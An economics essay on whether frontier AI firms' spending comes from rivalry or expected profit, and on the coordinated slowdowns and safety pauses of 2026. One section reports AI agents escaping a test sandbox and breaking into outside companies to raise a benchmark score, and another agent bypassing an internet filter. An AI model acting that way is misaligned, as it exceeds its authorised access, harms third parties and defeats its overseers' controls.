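When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had reason to fear that people might stop using its search engine. It also had reason to expect a profit, because people liked talking to a language model enough to make one worth selling. Both were reasons to buy the same chips and data centres. Most news about a rival gives a company both kinds of reason to spend. A better model from Anthropic threatens OpenAI's sales, but it also shows OpenAI that a better model is possible and that customers will pay for it.

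A company's response to a rival's setback reveals little about whether fear of rivals or expected profit drives its spending. If Meta's new model disappoints, Google has less to fear, and it also has some reason to think the next improvement will be harder than it hoped. Either change would lead it to spend a little less.

### What each motive predicts

To separate the motives, one needs events in which they would lead a company to do different things.

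| What happens | If expected profit drives the spending | If rivals drive it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals spend more, but the company's own orders don't change | Little change | The company spends more |
| The company's own orders fall, but rivals keep building | The company spends less | It keeps spending |
| Every rival stops | It carries on, perhaps more slowly | It cuts back sharply |

Companies surely have both motives, so the question is how much each one matters. Some of the predictions are also less reliable than they seem. In the three-firm contest described earlier, a firm did best to cut its spending when its rivals spent much more, so a company that doesn't match its rivals may still be reacting to them. And a company whose rivals all stopped would gain their customers, so it might build more even if fear had driven its spending until then.

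The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 came close to testing the two explanations. R1 was a new rival, but it also suggested that good models could be cheap to train and free for anyone to use. A company that cared only about returns had some reason to wait. Investors seem to have thought so, since Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value on 27 January. Over the next ten days, Microsoft and Meta kept to their spending plans, while Alphabet and Amazon announced plans well above what they had spent in 2024. That looks like rivalry, but Satya Nadella of Microsoft gave a reason based on profit: cheaper AI would be used so much more that total demand would grow. Usage has grown enormously since then, so he may well have been right.

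### Reading motives from the amount spent

Wachter and Wachter infer from capital expenditure that AI became about 2.7 times as productive, assuming that the last dollar each company invests just breaks even. In a contest, however, a company earns part of its return by taking customers from rivals. Suppose the last $100 of equipment earns Google the required $40 a year, but $10 of that is revenue Microsoft would otherwise have had. The purchase breaks even for Google but earns the two companies together only $30 a year, less than the required $40. An outsider who sees only the purchase can't tell how much of the return is new and how much was taken from rivals.

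Counting returns taken from rivals can greatly change the estimate of productivity growth. Suppose a fraction *f* of the return on the last dollar invested comes from rivals. By Wachter and Wachter's formulas, companies then want 1/(1 − *f*)^1.5 times as much equipment as they would if all of the return were new, or about 1.5 times as much when *f* is 25%. If *f* was zero in 2022 and is 25% now, productivity has grown by a factor of about 1.75 instead of 2.7. If *f* has risen from zero to 48%, the whole investment boom is consistent with no growth in productivity.

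Those are extreme cases, because cloud companies were already fighting over customers in 2022. If *f* was the same then as now, it cancels out and the estimate stays at 2.7. Only an increase in rivalry distorts the result, and nobody has measured *f* at either date. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge the general problem, citing an older result by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz that firms in a winner-take-all research race collectively invest too much. Their predictions are conditional on the leading firms "in aggregate, not destroying value". Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* calls the investment numbers a good measure of AI firms' beliefs. That seems right, but some of those beliefs may be about rivals rather than the technology.

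Measuring rivalry doesn't separate fear from expected profit either. *The AI investment race*, the working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), assumes that the companies are in a contest and estimates that they invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, so about a third of their spending would be above the efficient level. This doesn't show that fear explains a third of the spending, because every firm in the model invests for profit, including profit from taking rivals' customers. Nor does it show that the companies will lose a third of their money, because the efficient level is the one that is best for society, not for the companies.

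The ratio also doesn't show what a sole company would spend. A monopolist usually builds less than the efficient amount, to keep prices high. In the textbook case, where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises and every unit costs the same, it builds half the efficient amount. If the efficient amount were 100, the race would produce 150 and a monopolist 50. Rivalry would then account for 100 of the 150, or two-thirds of the spending. Half of that 100 would be good for society, and the other half, a third of all the spending, would be excessive.

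The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) is more cautious about motives than the model might suggest, saying only that the race "may be partly driven" by the perception that a few companies will dominate.

In Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's theory of creative destruction, a firm innovates less if it expects the next innovation to wipe out its profits soon. AI companies seem to contradict this, according to a commentary in the Stanford Economic Review (2026), because the rapid turnover of leading models hasn't discouraged them from investing. Fear of rivals could be the reason. But most of the money is spent on chips, which can run any company's models and which Wachter and Wachter assume last four years. Anthropic, by contrast, earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old. The continued spending is therefore harder to explain for OpenAI's and Anthropic's research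 than for Microsoft's data centres.

### Two "code red" alarms

Google's managers declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2022. Sundar Pichai "upended the work of numerous groups" and moved staff to AI products, according to a New York Times report quoted in 9to5Google's *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reported that every major Google service with more than a billion users was supposed to have generative AI within months. Pichai later said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", according to Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*. On his account, ChatGPT only brought the launch forward. He has a reason to say so, since few chief executives would want to admit that a start-up had set their strategy.

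The alarm affected Google's staff much more clearly than its capital expenditure. Alphabet's spending barely grew in 2023 and rose sharply only in 2024, although the company said in early 2023 that it would shift spending from offices to computing equipment. Amazon and Meta, which had also seen ChatGPT, cut their spending in 2023. Yu and colleagues date the start of the infrastructure race to that year, but by Wachter and Wachter's figures only Microsoft and Oracle clearly spent more than in 2022. The delay doesn't rule out fear, because a company can reassign engineers in a week but needs a year or more to plan and build a data centre. The delay also gave the companies time to see how many people would pay for ChatGPT.

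OpenAI declared its own code red on 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. Altman asked staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and postpone other work, including advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had been counting on some of the postponed projects to help it break even by 2030.

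OpenAI's decision to delay revenue because a rival had a better model is what we would expect if fear of rivals explained the spending. But advertising income depends on having users, so OpenAI was also protecting its later income. It began testing advertisements about ten weeks after the memo.

Despite the alarm over Gemini 3, there is no sign that OpenAI ordered more computing power in response. In early November 2025, before Gemini 3 came out, Altman said the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, the press reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing power by 2030. The figures cover different periods, so OpenAI may have cut its plans by less than they suggest.

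### Release dates and spending plans

Frontier companies often release models within hours of each other. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, and on 5 February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models for programming. Some of these coincidences would happen by chance, though others may reflect rivalry. Suppose five companies each release ten notable models a year, on random working days. Any two of them would release on the same day about 0.4 times a year, so the ten possible pairs would produce about four coincidences a year.

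A proper study would compare the real dates with a baseline like this, but no one seems to have published such a study. Even a clear result would be little evidence about spending, because a company can hold back a finished model for a week to spoil a rival's launch without changing its budget.

Spending forecasts also come in clusters. On 28 January 2026 Meta forecast that it would spend 115 to 135 billion dollars that year. Alphabet forecast 175 to 185 billion a week later, and Amazon about 200 billion the day after that. The companies report their results in the same few weeks every quarter, and Amazon can't have planned a 200-billion-dollar building programme in a day, so the sequence is not good evidence that each was responding to the forecast before it. The companies also serve many of the same customers, so an increase in demand would lead them all to raise their forecasts together.

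Microsoft's behaviour in early 2025 is more revealing, because the company slowed its expansion while its rivals sped up theirs. Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had given up plans for about two gigawatts of data centre capacity in the United States and Europe. They thought it had decided to support less of OpenAI's training work. They also reported that Google and Meta took over some of the capacity. Microsoft's quarterly capital expenditure fell slightly, from 22.6 to 21.4 billion dollars.

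A company that based its building plans on the orders it expected would pause as Microsoft did. Microsoft later ran short of capacity and went back to building as fast as it could. But the pause was brief and small, and Microsoft could still sell OpenAI's models throughout, so it never risked having nothing to offer.

### How much of the demand comes from the race itself

Customers clearly want a great deal of computing power. The price of renting Nvidia's Hopper chips, a 2022 design, was rising in spring 2026, according to Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture*. Old chips normally get cheaper, and would do so faster if companies had built more than anybody could use. Prices rose partly because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC couldn't make enough new chips, but renters pay more for old ones only if they have a use for them.

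Much of that work is research by frontier companies. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and training rather than on answering users' questions. To Microsoft, all of this looked like customer demand, but OpenAI might have needed much less computing power without rivals. A hyperscaler that responds only to its customers' orders can therefore still be building because those customers are competing with their rivals.

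Microsoft's accounts show about $625 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of 2025, about 45% of it from OpenAI. The remaining $340 billion or so, from other customers, had grown 28% in a year, while Microsoft's capital expenditure for the last quarter of the year had grown 66%. The comparison is rough because many customers pay for what they use without signing long contracts.

Some of the orders also come from circular financing, in which a supplier invests in an AI company that has agreed to buy its chips or computing power. The BIS reckons that a "sizeable share" of the sector's financing and future revenue comes from such deals and from data centres that outside developers build and lease back to the hyperscalers. It adds that companies disclose the terms poorly.

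Suppliers' investments cover only a small part of what OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to spend, although critics sometimes suggest that the suppliers are simply buying their own products. Microsoft had committed about 13 billion dollars to OpenAI when OpenAI agreed to buy another 250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, so even if all 13 billion came back, it would pay for only about 5% of the order. The 26 billion dollars that Anthropic raised from chipmakers and cloud companies in its private share sale is about 3% of its 895 billion in commitments. Customers and other investors have to supply nearly all the rest.

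A supplier's investment may have a larger effect than these percentages show, because it reassures other investors. Wang and Chen (2026) warn in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that the valuations of private AI companies may already reflect circular financing. If OpenAI can raise 20 billion dollars partly because Microsoft and Nvidia own shares in it, some of the apparent demand depends on their support.

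Circular deals, in which a supplier invests in its own customer, don't reveal the supplier's motive. Amazon and Google both own part of Anthropic and rent it computing power. Each may have invested because it expected a profit, or because it feared the other would otherwise get Anthropic's orders.

### Whether shareholders insist on it

Executives sometimes imply that investors would punish a company that spent less. The table shows share price changes on some days when investors reacted to large or rising capital expenditure. Amounts are in dollars.

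| Date | Company | Spending news | Share price | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2025 | Alphabet | About 75 billion planned for 2025 | −7% | Cloud revenue below forecasts |
| 30 October 2025 | Meta | Forecast raised to 70–72 billion, with faster growth in 2026 | −11% | Tax charge of about 16 billion |
| 30 October 2025 | Alphabet | Forecast raised from 85 to 91–93 billion | +2.5% | Record revenue |
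| 31 October 2025 | Amazon | About 125 billion planned for 2025 | +10% | Faster cloud growth |
| 11 December 2025 | Oracle | Forecast raised from 35 to 50 billion | −11% | Revenue below forecasts |
| 29 January 2026 | Meta | 115–135 billion planned for 2026 | +10% | Strong sales forecast |
| 29 January 2026 | Microsoft | Quarterly spending up 66% | −10% | Dependence on OpenAI |
| 6 February 2026 | Amazon | About 200 billion planned for 2026 | −6% | Weak profit forecast |

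Investors don't seem to reward spending in itself. They accepted it when sales were growing fast and sold the shares when sales disappointed or the spending looked too large. Meta announced big spending increases twice in three months, and its shares fell 11% the first time and rose 10% the second, when it also forecast strong sales. Share prices respond to many things in the same set of results, so none of these moves measures the effect of capital expenditure alone. They also don't show how investors would react if Google announced it was giving up frontier models, which they might dislike even more than a larger budget.

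Shareholders had earlier pushed Meta to spend less. In October 2022 the investor Brad Gerstner published an open letter asking the company to cut its capital expenditure by at least 5 billion dollars a year. Two days later Meta forecast that it would spend 34 to 39 billion in 2023, and the next day its shares lost about a quarter of their value. In February 2023 it lowered the forecast to 30 to 33 billion, and the shares rose 23% the next day, helped by a plan to buy back 40 billion dollars of stock. Investors still welcomed lower planned spending two months after ChatGPT's release.

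Meta could have ignored its outside shareholders, because Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes. He owns only about 13% of the company, but his shares carry ten votes each. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control just over half of its votes. Outside shareholders can't replace the board of either company without the founders' consent. Amazon and Microsoft have no controlling shareholder, so if ordinary shareholders were forcing companies to spend, these two should have increased their spending faster than Meta and Alphabet. But between 2022 and 2025, Amazon and Microsoft multiplied their spending by 2.2, while Meta and Alphabet multiplied theirs by 2.6.

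Founder control doesn't protect a company from outside investors if it needs to borrow. AI companies sold 243 billion dollars of bonds in 2025, up from 79 billion in 2023 (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the global economy*). Lenders don't earn more if AI succeeds beyond expectations, so they have less reason than shareholders to want companies to gamble. As companies rely more on debt, pressure from outside investors seems more likely to slow the spending than to speed it up.

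### What the law asks of directors

Delaware law governs Alphabet, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, among many others, and it gives directors a great deal of freedom to hold back, despite the common claim that they have a legal duty to maximise profit. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves properly and honestly believed that they were acting in the company's interest. A shareholder who wants to overturn a decision usually has to show a conflict of interest, bad faith or gross negligence, and not just that the directors were wrong about the market.

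In *Paramount v. Time* (1989), Time's directors had turned down a high offer for the company because they preferred their own plan to merge with Warner. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they didn't have to abandon a long-term strategy for a quick gain to shareholders. A board that decided to train smaller models for two years, because it expected better returns later or feared the cost of an accident, would be in a similar legal position.

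*Dodge v. Ford*, decided in Michigan in 1919, is the case people usually cite for a duty to maximise profit. Henry Ford wanted to keep the company's profits to build a huge new factory and lower the price of his cars. The court ordered him to pay a large dividend but refused to stop the factory, because "the judges are not business experts". So even in this case, the court let the company decide how much to invest.

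The directors of an ordinary company can't, however, say that they are slowing down purely for the good of humanity and that shareholders will get nothing from it. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge ruled against the controllers of the classified-advertising site Craigslist, who had openly put their community mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests when they adopted a takeover defence. Directors who wanted to slow down would have to connect the decision to the company's long-term value, which isn't hard when the danger includes lawsuits and lost customers. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm have more freedom to slow down for the public good, because both are public benefit corporations.

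The law gives the same protection to directors who spend too much. A shareholder who thought Meta was wasting $100 billion would have as little chance in court as one who thought it was spending too little.

### Evidence that would settle it

If a company cut its capital expenditure while its customers kept ordering, the cut would be strong evidence about why it had been spending, but how to interpret it would depend on what its rivals were doing. If the company made the cut after a court order or an accident forced a rival to stop building, competition had probably been driving its spending. If its rivals were still building at full speed, the cut would suggest that neither demand nor competition had forced the company to spend, unless it had run out of money.

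OpenAI's revenue stalled in the autumn of 2026 while its main rivals kept growing. If its sales stay flat for a year and it still orders more computing power, expected profit will be a less convincing explanation for the spending, though OpenAI could say that it expects the profit later.

Any such test needs better figures than the companies publish. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the level of hyperscalers' capital expenditure is hard to interpret because it includes spending on things other than AI, and that the companies are leasing more of their data centres. A company that switched from building to renting could appear to cut back while using just as many chips. A statistical study would also have very little data, because five companies reporting every quarter since the start of 2024 have produced only 55 observations by the autumn of 2026, and nearly all the series rise.

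Internal documents would be better evidence, because a proposal for a new data centre normally includes a forecast of the sales that will pay for it. If the forecast sales covered the cost only by including customers the company would otherwise lose to a rival, that would be strong evidence that fear explains the spending. If sales to new customers were enough to cover the cost, expected profit would be the better explanation. Lawsuits have already made Altman's and Microsoft's emails public, so some of these forecasts may become public too.

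## Whether one company can slow down alone

In January 2026 an interviewer in Davos asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so", he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) infer that each company would rather slow down, but only if its rivals did the same. If so, neither man thinks that racing is his company's best choice regardless of what the others do. These answers didn't commit either company to anything, though, and events later in 2026 gave better evidence of what the companies would do.

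### What the companies have promised

In the safety policy it published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, even if its competitors continued, except in extreme emergencies. Anthropic dropped that promise in a new version of the policy on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Leads at the frontier have mostly lasted weeks or months, so Anthropic may seldom have one it considers significant.

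The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully add to the overall risk. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

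A sensible argument for such clauses is that Google protects few people by restricting its own model if a rival's model already helps anyone break into a power station. But if every company acts on its clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for all the others.

In its 2018 charter, by contrast, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project came close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI has never acted on this promise, and the charter lets the company decide which rivals qualify.

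### From the July break-in to the White House Accord

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed testing environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. They did it to get a better score on a test of hacking skill, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". In June, Anthropic had called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause.

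The same month, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people signed. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI, and that the world lacks the tools to slow it deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so the employees don't seem to have been defying management.

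OpenAI then stopped some of its own training. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it was preparing for release. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 19 August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. But he pointed out that the companies had no formal agreement. The lull ended soon afterwards, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later.

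In his essay of 12 September, Amodei asked for outside evaluators inside each company, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised to match it. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei's general argument within a day. Mark Zuckerberg didn't join them and implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

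Axios and Martin both call the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma. Martin explains that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. But if that assurance would be enough for them to slow down, they are in an assurance game, not a prisoner's dilemma.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training bypassed a filter meant to keep it off the internet and questioned an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). In response, OpenAI paused all other training of its most capable models, along with testing and tool use. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

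On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The Accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not address how fast companies may develop AI.

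On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted stronger safeguards first and said Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. No incident had caused the delay. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving models to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Hours after the announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

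### What the pauses cost

These pauses are the nearest thing to a test of whether a company can slow down alone, but they were short and partial.

| When | Company | What it held back | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest run until 28 August | Preparation of GPT-6 Astra, released from 3 September |
| Summer | Anthropic | Riskier training environments, for several weeks | Other training, and the release of Claude Fable 5.1 |
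| From late September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Sales of its existing models |
| October | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on its successor, released by late November |
| From November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next flagship model, for at least six weeks | Smaller research projects |

The summer pauses did no visible damage, since both companies' revenue kept growing in the third quarter.

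OpenAI's revenue stalled in the autumn, when it paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, although the main cause was probably the cool reception for the model it had most recently released. Shelving Astra also left OpenAI with no improved flagship to offer in October, so it may have lost some sales by being cautious, but outsiders can't tell how many.

OpenAI also lost its shared lead on the index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 7 September, GPT-6 Astra was tied for first place with Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 points, and by the end of the month Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58. But Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, before OpenAI announced its broad pause, so the pause can at most have delayed OpenAI's response. That response, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by late November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. A week later, in *AI #197*, Mowshowitz called the model intelligent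 but less useful in many ways, and was still mostly using Opus 5.5.

Anthropic's delay is too recent to have driven customers away. At the rate OpenAI improved between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a six-week delay amounts to about a point and a half on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and Anthropic's smaller experiments will make up part of that. Investors seem to have taken the news calmly, since Anthropic's shares were still well above their offer price in early December.

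Investors might worry more if every company slowed down. Martin reports that AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei's first essay, and that Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share listing. Shareholders who accept a six-week delay at one company might not accept slower growth across the industry.

Even when a company delays a release for testing, its capabilities can keep growing, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out. No frontier company has yet stopped all its capability research for months while its rivals carried on.

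### When each company can see the other stop

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each develop their technology until they decide to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While the more advanced firm keeps developing, it may set off a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Only development carries this risk, so once both firms have stopped, they can safely sell what they have built.

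Each firm weighs the profit it would gain from further development against the added risk of disaster. If another month would raise its profits by 3% and bring a 2% risk of disaster, it does better to continue. If the risk has grown to 4%, it would rather stop, provided that its rival stops too. There is therefore a point in development after which a firm does better to stop if its rival has stopped.

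Suppose both firms reach this threshold and each can immediately see if the other stops. If A stops, B is alone in the race. B makes the same comparison, finds that going on isn't worth the risk, and stops too. A knows this in advance, so it can end the race by stopping first. Neither firm goes past the threshold, even though they have signed no agreement and no one can punish them for continuing.

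Two competing firms still develop the technology further than a monopolist would, because each counts the customers it can win from the other as part of its gain. In one of the paper's examples, where firms compete by lowering their costs, they go at most 15% further. In another, where they compete for shares of a prize, they go about 80% further with moderate settings.

### Late news and doubtful rivals

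The argument fails if a rival is slow to learn that a firm has stopped. Until the rival finds out, it takes business from that firm and may cause the disaster itself. The table uses an example from the paper, in which racing leads to disaster after one period on average. It shows expected future profits as multiples of current profit per period.

| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10.0 |
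| It stops, and its rival finds out after 1 period on average | 4.7 |
| It stops, and its rival finds out after 15 periods on average | 1.2 |
| It stops, and its rival finds out after 30 periods on average | 1.0 |
| It stops, and its rival never finds out | 0.7 |
| Both firms race until disaster | 1.2 |

If the average delay is longer than 15 periods, a firm that stops first does worse than one that races until disaster. Each firm then races because it expects the other to, although both would be about eight times better off if they stopped together. They could stop together if each expected the other to stop, but neither can make that happen by stopping first.

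The firms may also doubt that their rivals are reasonable. Fudenberg and Koh model this by supposing that some firms never stop, whatever they see. In the same example, with news taking two periods on average, both firms always race to disaster if each thinks the other has less than about a 9% chance of being reasonable. Between 9% and 17%, they may either stop together or race. Above 17%, a reasonable firm would be willing to stop first, and endless racing becomes steadily less likely as the percentage rises. These thresholds are low because racing is so deadly in the example that a reasonable firm would risk stopping first even for a small chance of ending the race. If the danger were smaller, firms would need to be more confident that their rivals were reasonable.

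Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make an agreement to stop harder to keep. If each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is reasonable, they can keep an agreement to stop on the same day as long as news takes more than 2.3 periods to arrive. If it arrives sooner, each firm is tempted to keep racing until it has proof that the other stopped, and the agreement collapses. Each firm is willing to stop first only when news takes less than about 0.6 periods. Inspectors who report quickly, but not quickly enough, might therefore do harm, at least among companies that barely trust each other.

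Real pauses, like OpenAI's, are temporary. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) therefore lets firms change their speed at any time. In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger depends on how far the best AI model is ahead of it. If the danger of getting ahead is low, the firms race. If it is high, pacing, which means keeping the best AI model level with safety research, is an equilibrium and endless racing isn't. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the others to do.

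Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that match its pace give up less growth. In one example, pacing requires only a fifth as much danger when safety research moves at 90% of the firms' top speed as when it moves at 50%. In another, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing, and then resumes racing, loses only about 1.5% of its expected profit, so racing is still its best reply, but by a small margin.

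In the model's equilibrium with pacing, a firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, and the leader may have to wait for it. Waiting would be a small concession between OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep overtaking each other, but a larger one if the firm behind were a company such as xAI.

Secret models are a more serious problem. If rivals learn about a model only when it is released, a company can build a large lead before anyone responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that, in the middle range of danger, pacing lasts only if the delay before rivals find out is short enough. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it.

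### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assigns dates to a similar conflict. His model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Reaching the end of the period early improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but going slower leaves more time for safety research. A catastrophe caused by any of the companies destroys all three.

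When the companies race, they spend half their computing power on capability research, get through the period in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint profit would cut this research to almost nothing. The period would then last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

To explain the gap, Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard to be worthwhile. For the three companies together, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough to make up for earning their profits a month later. A single company needs three times as much, 0.75 points, because slowing one company in three removes only a third of the danger. It needs another 7.5 points to make up for the better odds it gives its rivals, which brings the total to about 8.3 points.

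The next table shows what happens if one company slows down and its rivals then adjust. The last column follows from Gan's formulas.

| Share of computing power the company spends on capability research | Rivals' share | Chance of catastrophe if it slows alone | Chance of catastrophe if all three choose its share | Its chance of the prize if it slows alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no slowdown) | 50% | 75% | 75% | 33% |
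| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

In this model, a company that almost stops on its own achieves only 27% of the reduction in danger that a common rule would bring, and it gives up nearly all chance of winning the prize. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, because it keeps the rest of its business and everyone is more likely to survive. A more moderate slowdown, in which the company cuts its research to 10%, lowers its payoff by roughly 2% but also does little to reduce the danger.

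The model's inputs are assumptions. The 18 months, the three companies and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls them illustrative. He also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose the strength of competition that produces this result. The model therefore can't show that competition makes real companies race. If the assumed chance of catastrophe were 25% instead of 75%, a common rule would lower it to about 4%. If the assumed chance were below about 12%, no strength of competition would make the companies settle on the assumed speed.

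The model also leaves out what companies earn from customers during the race. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a company that cuts capability research from 64% of its computing power to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. While customers want more capacity than companies can supply, such a company might earn more for some months than it did before. It would eventually lose customers to rivals with better models. No one has measured how soon that would happen, although the timing matters more to a real company than most of the parameters in Gan's model.

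According to the model, the Accord won't slow the race, because each company would gain as much as before from going faster. The Accord's audits might lead companies to do more safety research. But if every company raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%, because companies would respond to the lower danger by racing harder.

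### Whether a bigger danger deters anyone

In the models by Fudenberg and Koh and by Gan, more danger generally gives companies more reason to slow down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that more danger may not give companies any more reason to slow down. Suppose that whoever deploys human-level AI first has a 50% chance of winning 100 and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe in which everyone loses 1,000. Deploying first is worth 50 − 500 = −450 on average. Waiting while a rival deploys is worth −500, because the catastrophe is just as likely and the company can no longer win the prize. The company is therefore better off by 50 if it deploys first, and this would still be true if everyone lost a million in the catastrophe. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which companies deploy despite an expected loss.

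The result depends on the rival deploying anyway and being no more careful. If a company can persuade its rival to hold back too, the choice is between −450 for deploying and 0 for holding back, and the size of the catastrophe matters a great deal. If the rival would test its model for longer and lower the risk from 50% to 45%, waiting would be worth −450, the same as deploying first, and with a worse catastrophe waiting would be better.

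Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't deter the companies, because the winner will still take everything. Events in 2026 count partly against this. The July break-in led OpenAI to pause some of its training and helped start the campaign for a common slowdown, but OpenAI released a more powerful model within two months.

Tan proposes to change the payoffs by making companies liable for the harm they cause or by having the winner share the prize. If the company in the example had to give half the prize to its rival, deploying first would be worth the same as waiting. Tan accepts that nobody could collect damages after an existential catastrophe. Liability could still make a company more careful beforehand, especially if the same carelessness also causes smaller accidents that end up in court.

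### What the companies would have to measure and check

A common limit needs something to measure. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A lower score is better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8, according to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026). Companies would agree not to go below a certain score until they could monitor their models well enough. Pachocki didn't name a first limit, and he conceded that better reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score. Companies would also have to agree on the test text and the scale. (Perplexity as textbooks define it can't fall below 1, so OpenAI's scale must be different.)

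Larsen and Dean would instead limit how much computing power companies use for capability research. Each company would regularly disclose how it uses its chips, and an independent auditor would check the disclosures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that if companies used no more than 15% of their computing power for this research from January 2027, AI would take a year longer to start rapidly improving itself, though they think a year probably isn't enough. The auditor would sometimes find it hard to decide what counts as capability research, because a company can train its next model on its conversations with customers. A company that reported every three months could also exceed the limit for most of that time before its rivals found out.

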